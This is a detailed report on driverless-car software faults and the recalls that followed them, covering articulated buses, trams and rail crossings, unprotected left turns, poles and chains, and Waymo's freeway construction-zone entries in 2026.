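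Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA the next day and updated all 300 of its vehicles on 25 March, two days after the crash. It decided on 29 March to file a recall and filed it on 3 April. The fault could also have affected the car's predictions for other articulated vehicles, such as tractor trailers. Cruise said its tests showed that the error would not recur, but it described the change only as a new software release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the software now always prioritises the visible section's movement or only corrects this sequence of events.

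The company judged the fault "exceptionally rare". It found no other collision with the same cause in more than one million miles of driving with nobody at the wheel. In simulations, similar crashes were extremely unlikely even in conditions very close to the real ones. The sequence of events supports this judgement. A car that comes up behind an articulated bus and never detects its front section cannot rely on that section when it is hidden, and the fault does not occur if the bus slows down later.

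The mileage is weaker evidence because the cars drove part of the million miles without the faulty code, which Cruise released on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. Cruise did not publish how often its cars encountered an articulated bus pulling out ahead of them during those ten weeks, which would be a better measure. Like Cruise's later update for emergency vehicles, the bus update has no long record on the road.

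### Buses and trams stuck behind stopped cars

A stalled robotaxi can hold up a bus or tram for longer than it holds up a car, because a bus needs more room to get past and a tram cannot leave its rails. Waymo's software has a rule against impeding priority vehicles, which include city buses, but the rule cannot help while a robotaxi is stopped and waiting for remote advice.

San Francisco's transport agencies recorded at least 92 incidents involving driverless cars from May to December 2022, according to GovTech. According to a city letter quoted by 48 Hills, 88 percent of incidents were on streets used by Muni, the city's bus and tram system, which is about 81 if the letter covers the same incidents. An incident on a Muni street does not necessarily delay a bus. The letter also described three cases in which four stalled robotaxis blocked four Muni lines. These would have delayed about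 11,700 riders at peak time, but all three happened off-peak, so the actual number was presumably much smaller.

The best count of actual blockages comes from the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency, which runs Muni, told state regulators that it had identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stalled Waymos blocked Muni vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

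The agency said its transit figures were "very significantly undercounted" because staff put running the service ahead of writing reports. The sources of the reports support this. Muni operators reported only three of the 42 incidents, so someone else must have reported at least four of the seven blockages, probably residents calling the city's 311 information line. Controllers also passed on other cases by word of mouth, and these were never written down. But the agency conceded that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut, which would have slowed buses anyway.

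SFCTA described more than 1,500 stalled Waymos, but Waymo told the regulators in its filing that 829 of its cars were operating in the outage area and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. SFCTA's figure therefore appears to count stoppages, about two per car. Fewer cars were competing for remote help than the account of the hearing suggested.

San Francisco cannot tell how many of those stoppages were on bus or tram routes, because Waymo claims the detailed data is confidential. The agency asked the regulators to reject such claims and publish the number, duration and location of stoppages. Waymo's later update for junctions where the traffic lights are out should help buses in another power cut, but it does little about cars that stall at other times.

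Waymo's cars may also obstruct buses more routinely, by parking at their stops. The cars received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines of $957,008, according to Electrek (2026). The most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was parking in stands reserved for buses and certain other vehicles. When a car occupies a bus stop, the bus may have to stop in the traffic lane while passengers step down into the road. The number of these tickets does not measure how often that happened, since the category covers more than bus stops and a car may leave before any bus arrives. It also depends on where parking officers patrol. Waymo received only 589 parking tickets in total in 2024, but its fleet has grown rapidly since then.

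### Cars on the tracks

A driverless car that stops on railway tracks while its software looks for a safe course may put its passengers in more danger, because a train cannot swerve and needs a long distance to brake.

In San Francisco, trams share some streets with other traffic, and cars can lawfully be on the rails. A video posted in early November 2025 showed a Waymo stalled on tracks in the city with a tram waiting behind it, according to *Self-driving Waymo stops in the middle of traffic in viral video*. A rider told Waymo's support line, "We are currently blocking a train." The agent passed the problem on and explained that staff could "provide suggestions to the car". The tram's operator got out and tried to wave the car away, but the operator, the riders and the agent were all unable to move it.

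On 7 January 2026, a Waymo car drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix. It stopped as a train approached, and its passenger got out. The car then continued along the tracks near another train, according to AI Incident Database's *Light-rail systems*, which records no collision or injury. Valley Metro, the transit operator, said that an employee saw the car on the northbound tracks at about 9 a.m. and that the scene was clear by 9:15, with no significant delays, according to NDTV's *Waymo Self-Driving Car With Passenger Inside Gets Stuck On Rail Track*.

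Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, told InsideEVs that Waymos do well on roads they know but "get confused when something completely blindsides them". This could explain the case if something temporary had diverted the car. It is less convincing if the tracks themselves confused the car, because they are permanent and can be marked on its map. The danger was also greater than the short delay suggests, because the passenger had to choose between staying in a car on the rails and walking across them.

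A Waymo stopped just short of an oncoming train at a railway crossing on 7 March 2026, according to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026). MotorBiscuit's *Waymo Pauses Railroad Crossings After Heart-Stopping Texas Train Near-Miss* probably covers the same event. The car had no passengers and had stopped on the wrong side of the crossing gate.

Waymo responded that its cars had crossed railways safely "millions of times". It said that the crossing lights had come on as its vehicles approached, and that they had made a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres before the tracks. Waymo referred to "instances", so more than one car may have stopped this way. Because the body of a train typically overhangs the rails by nearly a metre, the gap between car and train could have been little more than a metre and a half.

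Waymo paused its use of railroad crossings after the Texas case, but this did not correct how its cars choose where to stop. In November, a Waymo became stranded on a trolley crossing in San Diego. If the pause began in spring 2026, it had either ended by then or did not cover trams.

That crossing is near the County Center/Little Italy station. According to AI Incident Database, a witness said the trolley's operator braked before reaching the crossing. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes the Waymo reversing through a gate arm to get off the tracks while the gates were down and the warning lights were flashing. The car bent the gate and forced a waiting driver to back up. AI Incident Database dates the event to 16 November and The Machine Record to 17 November. The Machine Record lists no regulatory or court document as a source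 for its account.

Reversing through the gate was better than staying on the tracks, but the car's more serious error was stopping on the crossing in the first place. It is unclear from press accounts whether traffic ahead blocked the car, the software's confidence in its route dropped, or a remote worker was involved. If the damage to the gate passes the federal reporting threshold, Waymo must include the crash in its monthly report to NHTSA, due by 15 December.

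San Diego's transit agency said it was investigating. Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transportation officials also called for more local control over how driverless cars operate. In California, the state holds most of that power. Its new geofencing directives are designed for emergencies and would be awkward for managing a crossing that trolleys use every day.

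### Why assumptions about ordinary cars fail

Some buses and trams bend, so the rear does not always show what the whole vehicle is doing. Buses stop often and may pull out from the kerb and stop again almost at once, whereas a car that pulls out usually keeps going. A tram cannot steer round a stalled robotaxi as a car can, and buses and trams sometimes run on open paving that other vehicles cannot use. Software that handles ordinary traffic well can therefore misjudge a bus's movement, or leave a car where a tram cannot get past.

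Maps can solve part of the problem, as they can with fire station exits. Developers can mark reserved tracks as closed to cars, and crossings and bus stops as places where a car must not wait. A map cannot show whether an articulated bus is about to brake, so the software still has to give more weight to the section of the bus it can detect than to one it can only predict. Before driving onto the rails at a crossing, the car also has to check that there is enough room for it on the far side.

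## Left turns, junctions and narrow alleys

Before crossing tram tracks, a car has to check that there is room for it on the far side. Checking that there is enough time to turn left across oncoming traffic is harder, because that depends on what another driver does next. A green arrow makes this check unnecessary by holding oncoming traffic at a red light. Engineers call a left turn without a green arrow unprotected, and the driver has to find a gap in the traffic.

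Developers have also recalled software because cars hit a pole in an alley, chains across their path and a pickup truck being towed, or because they stopped over the centre line near junctions. In most of these recall filings, developers attribute the problem to how the software judged an object, such as where it would go or how serious a collision with it would be, rather than to sensor failure.

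### The gap a left turn needs

Suppose a driverless car needs five seconds to cross the oncoming lane and clear the junction, and an oncoming car is doing 40 miles an hour, or about 18 metres a second. The oncoming car covers about 90 metres in that time, so the turning car needs at least that much space before it sets off. Adding a two-second safety margin increases the gap to about 125 metres.

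An oncoming driver who is speeding covers the same distance in less time. The stopping distances below assume that the oncoming driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 4 metres per second squared.

| Oncoming speed | Time to cover 90 metres | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 8.1 seconds | 32 metres |
| 40 mph | 5.0 seconds | 67 metres |
| 50 mph | 4.0 seconds | 96 metres |

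If the software expects an oncoming car to be going 40 miles an hour but it is going 50, the oncoming car arrives a second before the turning car is clear. The oncoming driver can still prevent a collision by braking and arriving after about 5.4 seconds, just behind the turning car. But if the turning car stops in the lane because its software becomes uncertain, the oncoming car hits it at about 15 miles an hour. Driverless cars usually stop when their software is uncertain, but halfway through a left turn that can be the most dangerous response. The software therefore has to resolve any uncertainty before the car crosses the line.

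Radar measures the oncoming car's speed directly, but the software also has the harder task of predicting whether the driver will keep to that speed and whether the car will go straight on or turn. The car's lane, its indicator and any slowing down are clues, but drivers sometimes signal without turning or turn without signalling.

Waiting for a longer gap also carries a risk, because drivers behind may expect the car to go. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a March 2026 crash in which a Tesla robotaxi was correctly waiting for an oncoming vehicle in a left-turn lane at a flashing yellow arrow, which permits a turn after giving way. The car behind moved forward and hit it. In July 2025, another Tesla stopped to give way in a right-turn lane, then crept forward at 2 miles an hour, and an SUV hit it from behind. The Tesla's safety monitor,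 an employee on board to supervise, later sought medical care for pain.

Roundabouts require a similar judgement at lower speeds. A vehicle circulating at 20 miles an hour covers about 36 metres in four seconds, so the gaps are shorter, but the driverless car still has to predict whether that vehicle will leave at the next exit or continue across its path. The recalls that Pony.ai, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox filed from 2022 to 2025 over junctions, alleys and barriers do not mention roundabouts. This is only weak evidence that the cars handle roundabouts well, because hesitating at an entry or taking the wrong exit would seldom lead to a recall.

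### Cruise's left turn of June 2022

On 3 June 2022 a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel was turning left at a junction in San Francisco when another car hit it. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) gives this sequence:

1. A car approached from the opposite direction at about 40 miles an hour, in a lane for buses and right turns with a limit of 25.
2. The Cruise began its turn, and its software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise's path.
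3. A safety feature called the "reflexive planner" braked hard to avoid a severe front-end collision.
4. The other car left the right-turn lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise's rear right side.

Gizmodo reported two injuries. According to Cruise, the police report listed the other vehicle as most at fault because it was speeding in a turn-only lane.

The software's forecast was reasonable in that cars in a right-turn lane normally turn right. But the other car was going too fast to turn without braking hard first. A right turn with a radius of 10 metres at 40 miles an hour would need a sideways force of more than three times the car's weight, and tyres on a dry road can supply a force roughly equal to the car's weight. Software that gave more weight to speed might have predicted that the driver was misusing the lane to pass other traffic, and kept the Cruise moving. How clear this was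 at the time depends on how far away the other car was when the software made its forecast.

The speed is also relevant to whether the Cruise should have started the turn. A car takes five seconds to cover 56 metres at the 25-mile-an-hour limit, but just over three seconds at 40 miles an hour.

Cruise stressed that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. One event is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the true rate could be several times higher or lower. One collision per 123,560 turns would still be a high rate for a large fleet. If each of Waymo's roughly 51,000 daily rides in California included one unprotected left turn, that rate would produce a collision every two or three days.

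After the crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and shrank its service area. On 6 July it updated the software on all 80 cars, then gradually allowed the turns again. The update improved the software's predictions, and Cruise said the new version would have avoided the collision. Replaying a known crash is a necessary test, but it cannot show how the software would handle a driver who breaks the rules in some other way. Less than nine months after the update, a Cruise car hit the articulated bus in San Francisco because its software again relied on a prediction that the other vehicle's movement contradicted.

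Cruise described its recall filing of 29 August as voluntary and "in the interest of transparency to the public". NHTSA replied that the law required it, according to Euronews (2022). The disagreement also mattered for other developers, because a company that regards recalls as voluntary can decide for itself which crashes require one.

### Pony.ai's shutdown after a turn

A crash just after a turn may have little to do with the turn. On 28 October 2021, a Pony.ai test car with no safety driver turned right in Fremont, California, then hit a lane divider and a street sign, according to IoT World Today's *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software*. Nobody was injured.

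Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) traces the crash to a rounding error. Computers store many numbers approximately, so two calculations of the same position can differ slightly. A diagnostic check meant to detect when the car had lost its position treated such a difference as a real mismatch and shut down the whole driving system. The car's momentum carried it into the sign less than two and a half seconds later. The filing gives no speed, but even at 15 miles an hour a car covers nearly 17 metres in that time.

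Pony.ai corrected the check that evening and updated its cars the next day. The correction stops this false alarm, but the remedy in the filing does not change what happens when the system shuts down for a good reason, when a car with nobody on board would have nothing to steer it to a safe stop.

The Robot Report noted that California suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing. In February 2022 NHTSA told the company that it considered the fault a safety defect and asked for a recall. A week later Pony.ai filed a recall for three cars, the first for an automated driving system.

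### Waymo's towed pickup, utility pole and chains

Two Waymos hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other on 11 December 2023. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards while driving straight ahead in a center turn lane. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned, so it trailed at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. The first Waymo approached from behind in that lane and touched the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo later hit the pickup too. Both contacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was injured.

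The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo did not publish the prediction, but a towed vehicle normally follows directly behind the truck, so software that expected this would have predicted that the lane would clear. Cruise's software made a similar mistake with the articulated bus.

Waymo called the arrangement exceptionally rare, which is plausible. Two of its cars still hit the pickup within a short time of each other, because it was still on the road and both cars ran the same software. A fleet can repeat a mistake until someone changes the software or warns the other cars, whereas one human driver's mistake has little effect on what the next driver does. Waymo finished updating the affected fleet of 444 cars a month later.

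On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The person who had ordered the ride heard the crash, according to The Drive. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be true for a collision of this kind:

- The pole, or something like it, stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface on which the car could drive.
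- The software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away.

The filing does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Such a score is useful because a car that braked for every plastic bag would endanger the traffic behind it. The software apparently detected the wooden pole but gave it little importance. Under the fourth condition, the crash might not have happened if a dustbin had been standing beside the pole.

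Waymo changed both the software and the map for all 672 cars. The software now responds better to poles, and the map shows a hard edge around them. Either change could have prevented the Phoenix crash, because the crash required all four conditions. The map change helps only where Waymo has marked the pole, but the software change should also help with poles missing from the map. The Drive reported that engineers installed the update in person at Waymo's premises rather than over the air.

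Safe Autonomy (2024), a blog on automated vehicle safety, found no sign that faulty equipment contributed to the crash, but noted that ending a trip abnormally is notoriously hard to do safely because a malfunction may be the reason for ending it. Cars pull over at the end of ordinary rides, but many driverless cars are also meant to reach safety this way when something goes wrong, so a weakness in that manoeuvre matters more than a slow collision in an alley suggests.

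Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with barriers such as gates and chains between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. The company attributed some to how its software detected the barrier and others to how it responded. A gate that was open when the company mapped the street may be closed when the car arrives. A chain hung between two posts is thin, so the sensors may detect little of it and the gap may look like an entrance.

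Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA began asking about it in May 2024. It released the key update on 7 November and had installed it on every car by 26 December. It filed the recall for 1,212 cars in May 2025. The company says the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, not that it ended them. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and the filing does not show whether that car had the new software.

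### Zoox's four recalls of 2025

Zoox recalled its software four times in 2025. The first recall, in March, covered 258 vehicles and followed two incidents, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025).

The next recall concerned a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April between an empty Zoox and a passenger car. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a situation in which a car edges out of a driveway towards the Zoox's lane and then stops. Above 40 miles an hour, the Zoox's software could place too much confidence in a prediction that the other car would pull out, plan its path accordingly, and have no time left to correct it when the car stayed put. As in a left turn, the Zoox had to predict what another driver would do, although here it had the right of way.

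A safer plan would allow for both possibilities, for example by slowing enough to be able to stop whether or not the other car pulled out. The software leaves less room when its forecast is more confident, so an overconfident forecast does more harm than a vague one. Zoox stopped all its driverless vehicles after the crash. Two days later it let them drive again where speeds stayed below 40 mph, and it lifted that restriction after updating the software.

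Avride, whose cars still carry an operator on public roads, reported a related fault in 2026. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which covers 223 vehicles, says that the software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence", moving towards a neighbouring lane without properly giving way. Like Waymo's school bus update, the remedy goes beyond better forecasts. It limits the manoeuvres and blocks a lane change when the software identifies a possible conflict. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May after 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026. Avride released the corrective updates from January to March, so some of the cars involved may already have had part of the fix.

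Zoox's third recall came after an e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox in San Francisco on 8 May 2025 and fell beside it. The Zoox then began to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), software in a vehicle that was stopped or moving at less than half a metre a second could lose track of a person lying in certain places right next to it. Zoox again halted its driverless service until it installed an update.

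The last recall of the year began with a wide right turn. On 26 August a Zoox crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped there briefly. Zoox then searched its driving data and by 5 December had found 62 cases in which its vehicles had crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near a junction, or about four a week. None led to a collision, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). The company named several causes:

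- **Mislabelled double-parked vehicles.** If software takes a car in a queue for a double-parked one, for instance, it may pull out to pass and get stuck beside the queue.
- **Unexpected changes of route.** A car that learns late that it has to turn may cut across a line to do so.
- **Clumsy attempts to keep a junction clear.** Here the software was following a good rule, against blocking cross traffic, but moved the car into another lane to obey it.

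Zoox's update on 7 November dealt with only some of the crossings. The company kept monitoring and installed a second update on 19 December. Checking how its vehicles drove after the first update was a better test of the remedy than replaying one crash. But Zoox itself decided which crossings were unnecessary, and the filing does not give the number of crossings after each update or the distance driven.

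### How long the fixes took

The companies' filings show how much time passed between the first event they describe and an update on every affected car.

| Company and error | Vehicles | First event described | Update complete | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, shutdown | 3 | 28 October 2021 | 29 October 2021 | 1 |
| Cruise, left turn | 80 | 3 June 2022 | 6 July 2022 | 33 |
| Waymo, gates and chains | 1,212 | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | 753 |
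| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 32 |
| Waymo, utility pole | 672 | 21 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 16 |
| Zoox, car in driveway | 270 | 8 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 9 |
| Zoox, fallen rider | 270 | 8 May 2025 | 21 May 2025 | 13 |
| Zoox, lane crossings | 332 | 26 August 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 115 |

The two slowest fixes were for errors that recurred in many places and had more than one cause. When an error shows up in one clear crash, engineers have a single scene to reproduce and correct. The companies may also have felt less urgency because neither the errors at gates nor the lane crossings had injured anyone, though they took only days to fix several other errors that had caused no injuries.

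### Driving in the opposing lane

Wrong-way driving often doesn't result in a crash report. When NHTSA began investigating Waymo in May 2024, its *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) listed 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. The agency had learned from publicly available reports, not from Waymo's crash filings, that some cars had driven in opposing lanes near oncoming traffic.

A month later, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) how it defines the conditions in which a car may use an opposing lane. Drivers often have to cross the centre line to pass a double-parked lorry, so a complete ban would not work. The software must therefore be allowed to drive on the wrong side and be able to judge reliably when to do so and when to return. In the letter, the agency also complained of collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

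The investigation eventually covered 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The increase is probably largely because NHTSA asked Waymo for every incident of several kinds, including minor contact with a parked car. NHTSA closed the case in July 2025, citing its analysis of the data and Waymo's recalls over the utility pole and the barriers, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). Neither recall dealt with opposing lanes, so the filings don't cover why the cars were in them or what Waymo changed to keep them out.

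Tesla's best-known error at a junction happened in Austin in June 2025, on the first day of its paid robotaxi rides. The investor Rob Maurer filmed his robotaxi entering a junction from a left-turn-only lane. The car hesitated, swerved right and continued into an empty lane meant for oncoming traffic, then crossed a double yellow line to get back while someone sounded a horn, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Videos Show Speeding, Driving into Wrong Lane* (2025). CBS News put the time in the opposing lane at 10 seconds. NHTSA contacted Tesla about this and other videos.

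The clip is good evidence that the error happened, but no evidence of how often it happens, because people rarely post videos of ordinary left turns. It does not show the cause either. A late change of route, which Zoox blamed for some of its own lane crossings, could explain what the car did.

Official records do contain the same kind of error in a different product. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), into a Level 2 system available on about 2.9 million privately owned Teslas. It cites two crash reports, 18 complaints and two media reports of cars that entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines, or tried to turn onto a road past wrong-way signs. It also cites four crash reports, six complaints and one media report of cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or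 turned from a through lane. Some complaints appear in both groups.

These figures leave out errors that drivers corrected without complaining, and they cannot be used to calculate an error rate for Tesla's robotaxis. They do suggest that some errors are specific to one location. Several crashes in which the system entered a junction against a red light happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there. The system may still make the same mistake at similar junctions elsewhere.

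### What Tesla's robotaxi reports show

Tesla withheld the descriptions in its robotaxi crash reports as confidential for almost a year. In May 2026 it released all 17, for crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Every car had a safety monitor on board. None of the crashes involved driving in an opposing lane, so the problem in Maurer's video is separate from those in the crash reports.

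In seven of the 17 incidents, another road user ran into a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward at a junction. The Teslas' own errors mostly involved fixed or parked objects in tight spaces. In September 2025 a car turned left across traffic into a car park and hit a metal chain at 6 miles an hour, with a passenger on board. The next month another turned left into a residential street, and its mirror struck a trailer hitch sticking out from a driveway. In January 2026 one reversed because an alley was blocked and hit a wooden electricity pole at 1 mile an hour. Another scraped a parked tow truck on a narrow street that month.

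The chain and the pole that the Teslas hit resemble the objects in two recall filings Waymo had already published. Developers can read each other's filings, but these describe the behaviour and seldom give enough detail to copy the fix. Electrek suspected that radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound, could have helped Tesla. They might have, especially in reverse, but a Waymo car with lidar and radar still hit a pole because its software gave the pole a low damage score.

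Remote operators caused some of the other crashes. In July 2025 a Tesla would not move from the side of a street, and its safety monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, turned the car left, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. A third such crash, in Houston, was among the 22 robotaxi crashes Tesla had reported by July 2026, according to Electrek (2026). The first two cars were travelling just under the 10 mph limit that Tesla told Senator Markey it sets for remote driving. The limit probably kept the damage small, but the operators still did not have a clear enough view, or enough time, to avoid a stationary fence and barricade.

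## Closed lanes and construction zones

When a crew closes a freeway lane for roadworks, the tarmac and painted lines usually stay as they were. A driverless car's map still shows an open lane, and the car's position on that map is still correct. Only the signs, cones and work vehicles show that traffic must keep out. The car makes an error in this kind of map mismatch if it follows the map into the closed lane.

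Waymo reported at least 24 such entries on American freeways in 2026, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn. None led to a collision or an injury. Between the two groups, the company installed new software meant to keep its cars out of construction zones, so the autumn entries are a direct test of that fix.

### Clues to a closure, and how software misses them

Waymo (2017) described comparing sensor readings with a map built in advance. This method locates the car well but detects closures poorly, because nearly everything the sensors detect in a coned-off lane still matches the map. If a road crew has also shifted the lanes and painted temporary lines, the sensors do detect a difference, but the software must then choose between two sets of lines.

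Highway departments publish many planned closures in advance, so a company can mark a stretch as closed before any car sets out. The schedule will be wrong if the crew starts early, finishes late or moves to the next exit, and it cannot include a lane that police close after a crash. Someone also has to match the notice, which may give only a road number and two exits, to the right lanes and ramps on the map.

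A sign or barricade at the ramp is the car's next chance to stay out of the closed area. The software has to read a sign whose wording varies more than a stop sign's, work out which ramp the sign refers to, and check whether it applies at that hour. A car that misses the sign and goes down a closed ramp may already be inside the construction zone when it reaches the freeway, with no line of cones left to cross.

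Drivers already on the freeway depend mostly on the cones, which can stand far apart on a fast road. If the gap is 40 metres, a car doing 65 miles an hour passes a cone every 1.4 seconds, and each gap is about eight car lengths long. Software that checks only for enough room to drive will find it between the cones. It has to treat them as one continuous barrier, much as it has to recognise that two patrol cars parked at an angle close a street.

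Other drivers' behaviour is also a clue that a lane is closed, because a whole lane of traffic rarely merges to one side without a reason. But the merging leaves the closed lane empty, which can make it look like a good way round the queue. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman suggested that this explains some of Waymo's entries into closed lanes.

Software can also make the opposite error and treat cones as a barrier when the car needs to get past them. Hawkins reports in *A Driverless Waymo Got Stuck in Traffic* that a Waymo minivan got stuck at a junction in Chandler, Arizona, where cones blocked its lane. The company sent a crew to fetch it, and the minivan began to drive away when they arrived. Such a mistake mostly causes delay on a city street, but a car that stops for cones in an open freeway lane risks being hit from behind at full speed. The software therefore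 has to weigh the closure against the traffic around the car.

### Thirteen entries in the spring

According to Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. The earliest incident that Waymo dated was on 11 April 2026, when one of its cars drove past a ramp closure sign in Phoenix and into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same there on 19 April. In the filing that became NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described these closures as planned in advance. Neither the schedule nor the sign kept the cars out, although Waymo did not say whether it had the schedules at the time.

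On 20 April Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the entries. It restricted freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures. Waymo gave no further detail. Koopman took the mitigations to be measures such as keeping cars out of construction zones already marked on the map.

The restriction had ended by 18 May, when seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area crossed a line of cones from an open lane into lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", according to The Washington Times (2026). Wilkins reports that one car sped through the zone with a couple on board while police chased it. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that one rider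 who feared for their life was offered three free rides.

Waymo said that in the spring entries its software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding "other freeway hazards", so the public cannot tell which cause applied to which car. In the second case, the software may have detected the closure but crossed the cones to avoid something it rated as more dangerous, perhaps a slow or merging vehicle.

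Slade's description fits either cause. The software might have steered across the cones to avoid drivers squeezing in from a lane that was ending, or it might not have detected the closure and treated the empty lane as an open lane it could move into.

The ranking error resembles the one behind the school bus recall. That error was simple to correct because a car should almost never pass a loading school bus, but a rule never to cross cones would be too strict on a freeway. If a lorry jackknifes ahead, a closed lane may be the safest place to go when it is empty and the worst when workers are in it. The software can rank its options correctly only if it has recognised the construction zone and can detect people among the machinery.

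Waymo's description of the defect includes driving "at speed", which matters a great deal for workers' safety. A car braking firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, needs about 106 metres to stop from 65 miles an hour and about 16 metres from 25, not counting the time the software takes to react. Waymo did not publish the cars' speeds.

On 19 May, the day after the Bay Area entries, the Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving again until Waymo had found and dealt with the causes. The company's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo's report is dated 12 June (NHTSA, 2026). The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo cars then able to drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel. They used the company's fifth-generation system, which is in its Jaguars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered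 freeway construction zones*.

Koopman argued that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on 11 April and considered a halt without waiting for more incidents. The filing lists no action between that day and 20 April, though Waymo may have begun work it did not report. Waymo did act within a day of each cluster of entries. Quartz (2026) quotes Waymo's statement that it "voluntarily restricted freeway operations" and notified regulators on its own initiative.

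The decision to return to freeways after April looks worse in hindsight. As far as Waymo described them, the April measures dealt with freeway closures that the company could learn about and respond to. The seven cars in May failed differently, by driving through a line of cones beside them.

### What the June remedy covered

Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, started returning them to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. It presumably sent only updated cars onto freeways before the update was complete, but it does not confirm this in its filing.

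The version of the filing that NHTSA received on 17 June promised only better performance in and around construction zones. Waymo's amendment of 2 July lists the changes:

- The software recognises freeway construction zones better.
- It gives construction zones a more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards.
- It slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone.
- It responds better to emergency vehicles, again when it detects that the car may be in such a zone.
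- Staff can better identify planned closures and keep cars away from them, and remote assistance can do more for a car that has already entered one.

The first two changes address the two stated causes. The others would limit the harm if a car entered a zone anyway, which suggests that Waymo did not expect to prevent every entry. Slowing down is a sensible precaution, since a false alarm delays the passengers only a little. But a car that enters because its software has not recognised the zone will keep its speed until the software detects further evidence, such as a work lorry or a second line of cones.

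Waymo published no test results with the amendment. It could have reported how many coned-off lanes the updated cars encountered, either on the road between 16 and 25 June or in simulation, and what share they stayed out of. Without these figures, regulators and the public could judge the remedy only by waiting to see whether cars entered more closed lanes.

### Eleven entries in the autumn

The new entries into closed lanes began on 1 October, by Waymo's count. Rivers reports that the company's November filing, numbered 26E086, lists eight by 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins. The three cars on 9 November drove into lanes that crews had marked with cones as closed for construction.

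In the best-known case, three Waymos drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, but the date is uncertain. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a California DMV spokesperson dated it to 5 November. Rivers also places a three-car entry on that day, but his account of the recall documents has three cars entering closed lanes on 9 November. Either there were two such incidents or one of the dates is wrong.

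The total is 11 whether the Burlingame cars entered on 5 or 9 November, because entries on 5 November would be among the first eight. The date does matter for judging the 6 November update. If the Burlingame cars entered on 5 November, Waymo changed its software the next day, and three other cars entered on 9 November despite the change. If they entered on 9 November, the update had already failed in the case that prompted the state's response.

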